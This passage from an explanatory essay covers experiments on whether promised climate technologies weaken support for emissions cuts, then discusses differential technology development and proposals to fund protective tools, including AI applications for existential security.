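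Experiments on other promised solutions give mixed results. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues told some Americans about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air (*Climatic Change*, 2017). Learning about them made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions. But Christine Merk and colleagues found the opposite effect in a German experiment with more than 650 people (*Environmental Research Letters*, 2016). Participants who had learned about reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere spent more on offsetting emissions, apparently because the idea frightened them.

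A cheap climate measure can reduce support for an expensive one, even when the cheap one is already available. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019 that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose to enrol households in green electricity plans by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests that honest estimates of how much AI can cut emissions would weaken support for other climate policies less than a general promise that AI will fix the climate.

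These studies measured the choices of individuals, not governments, and no comparable experiment on promises about AI appears to have been published. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson examined climate policy since the early 1990s and argued that successive technological promises had helped governments put off deeper emissions cuts. Their history fits the worry, but it can't show what governments would have done without the promises. Schmidt's remarks show that influential people use the argument, but not that it has changed any policy.

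### Developing protective tools first

An alternative to speeding up or slowing down all of AI is to influence the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and other funders advance technologies that reduce risk and, where possible, delay those that increase it. Its model is clean energy, which governments supported early so that it could replace fossil fuels.

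Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter partly based on the same work, describes three ways a technology can protect people. It can make a dangerous technology safer, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. It can limit the harm from outside, as car seat belts do, or it can replace the dangerous technology altogether. Solar panels are a successful replacement. Their price has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it to

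0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 11%

of its starting level. Early public spending helped because it brought those doublings forward.

The nuclear locks were less successful at first. Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed their use for years and the codes may have been set to all zeros. He concludes that the approach works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. That is a good reason not to count general AI as protective just because some of its uses are protective.

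The narrower tools are easier to judge. Methane detection is a good candidate for extra funding because a map of leaking wells would be little use to an attacker. Software that recognises nuclear tests is also mainly protective, although a country could use a copy to practise hiding its tests. A program that finds mobile missile launchers can help both treaty analysts and military planners, so funding it may raise the risk of war. Funders could instead support software that detects missile loading at silos, whose positions rivals already know. Funders face the same kind of choice with programs that interpret underground surveys, because these programs can find either places to store carbon dioxide or new oil to burn.

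*AI Tools for Existential Security*, published in March 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, applies this approach to AI itself. Forethought wants people who work on existential risk to speed up particular applications, such as AI forecasting systems and automated AI safety research. It suggests that perhaps 30% of these people should focus on this, in a passage quoted in *Expanding EA's AI builder community writing about my job*.

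Part of the appeal is that one group can often build a useful tool by itself, while delaying a dangerous one may require everyone to agree. If each of ten funders has a 20% chance of supporting a protective tool, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 89%.

The same calculation applies to ten developers who might each release something harmful, which is why restraint is so difficult.

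It is less clear how much these tools would reduce the risk of war. Better forecasts might warn leaders of a crisis, but nobody has shown that an AI forecasting or negotiating system has prevented one. A tool built around today's best model may also be obsolete within a year. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* gives this as a reason to prefer projects that bring benefits soon, or to collect high-quality data that later models can use. For nuclear safeguards, inspectors could start collecting such data now by filming staged diversions of nuclear material.
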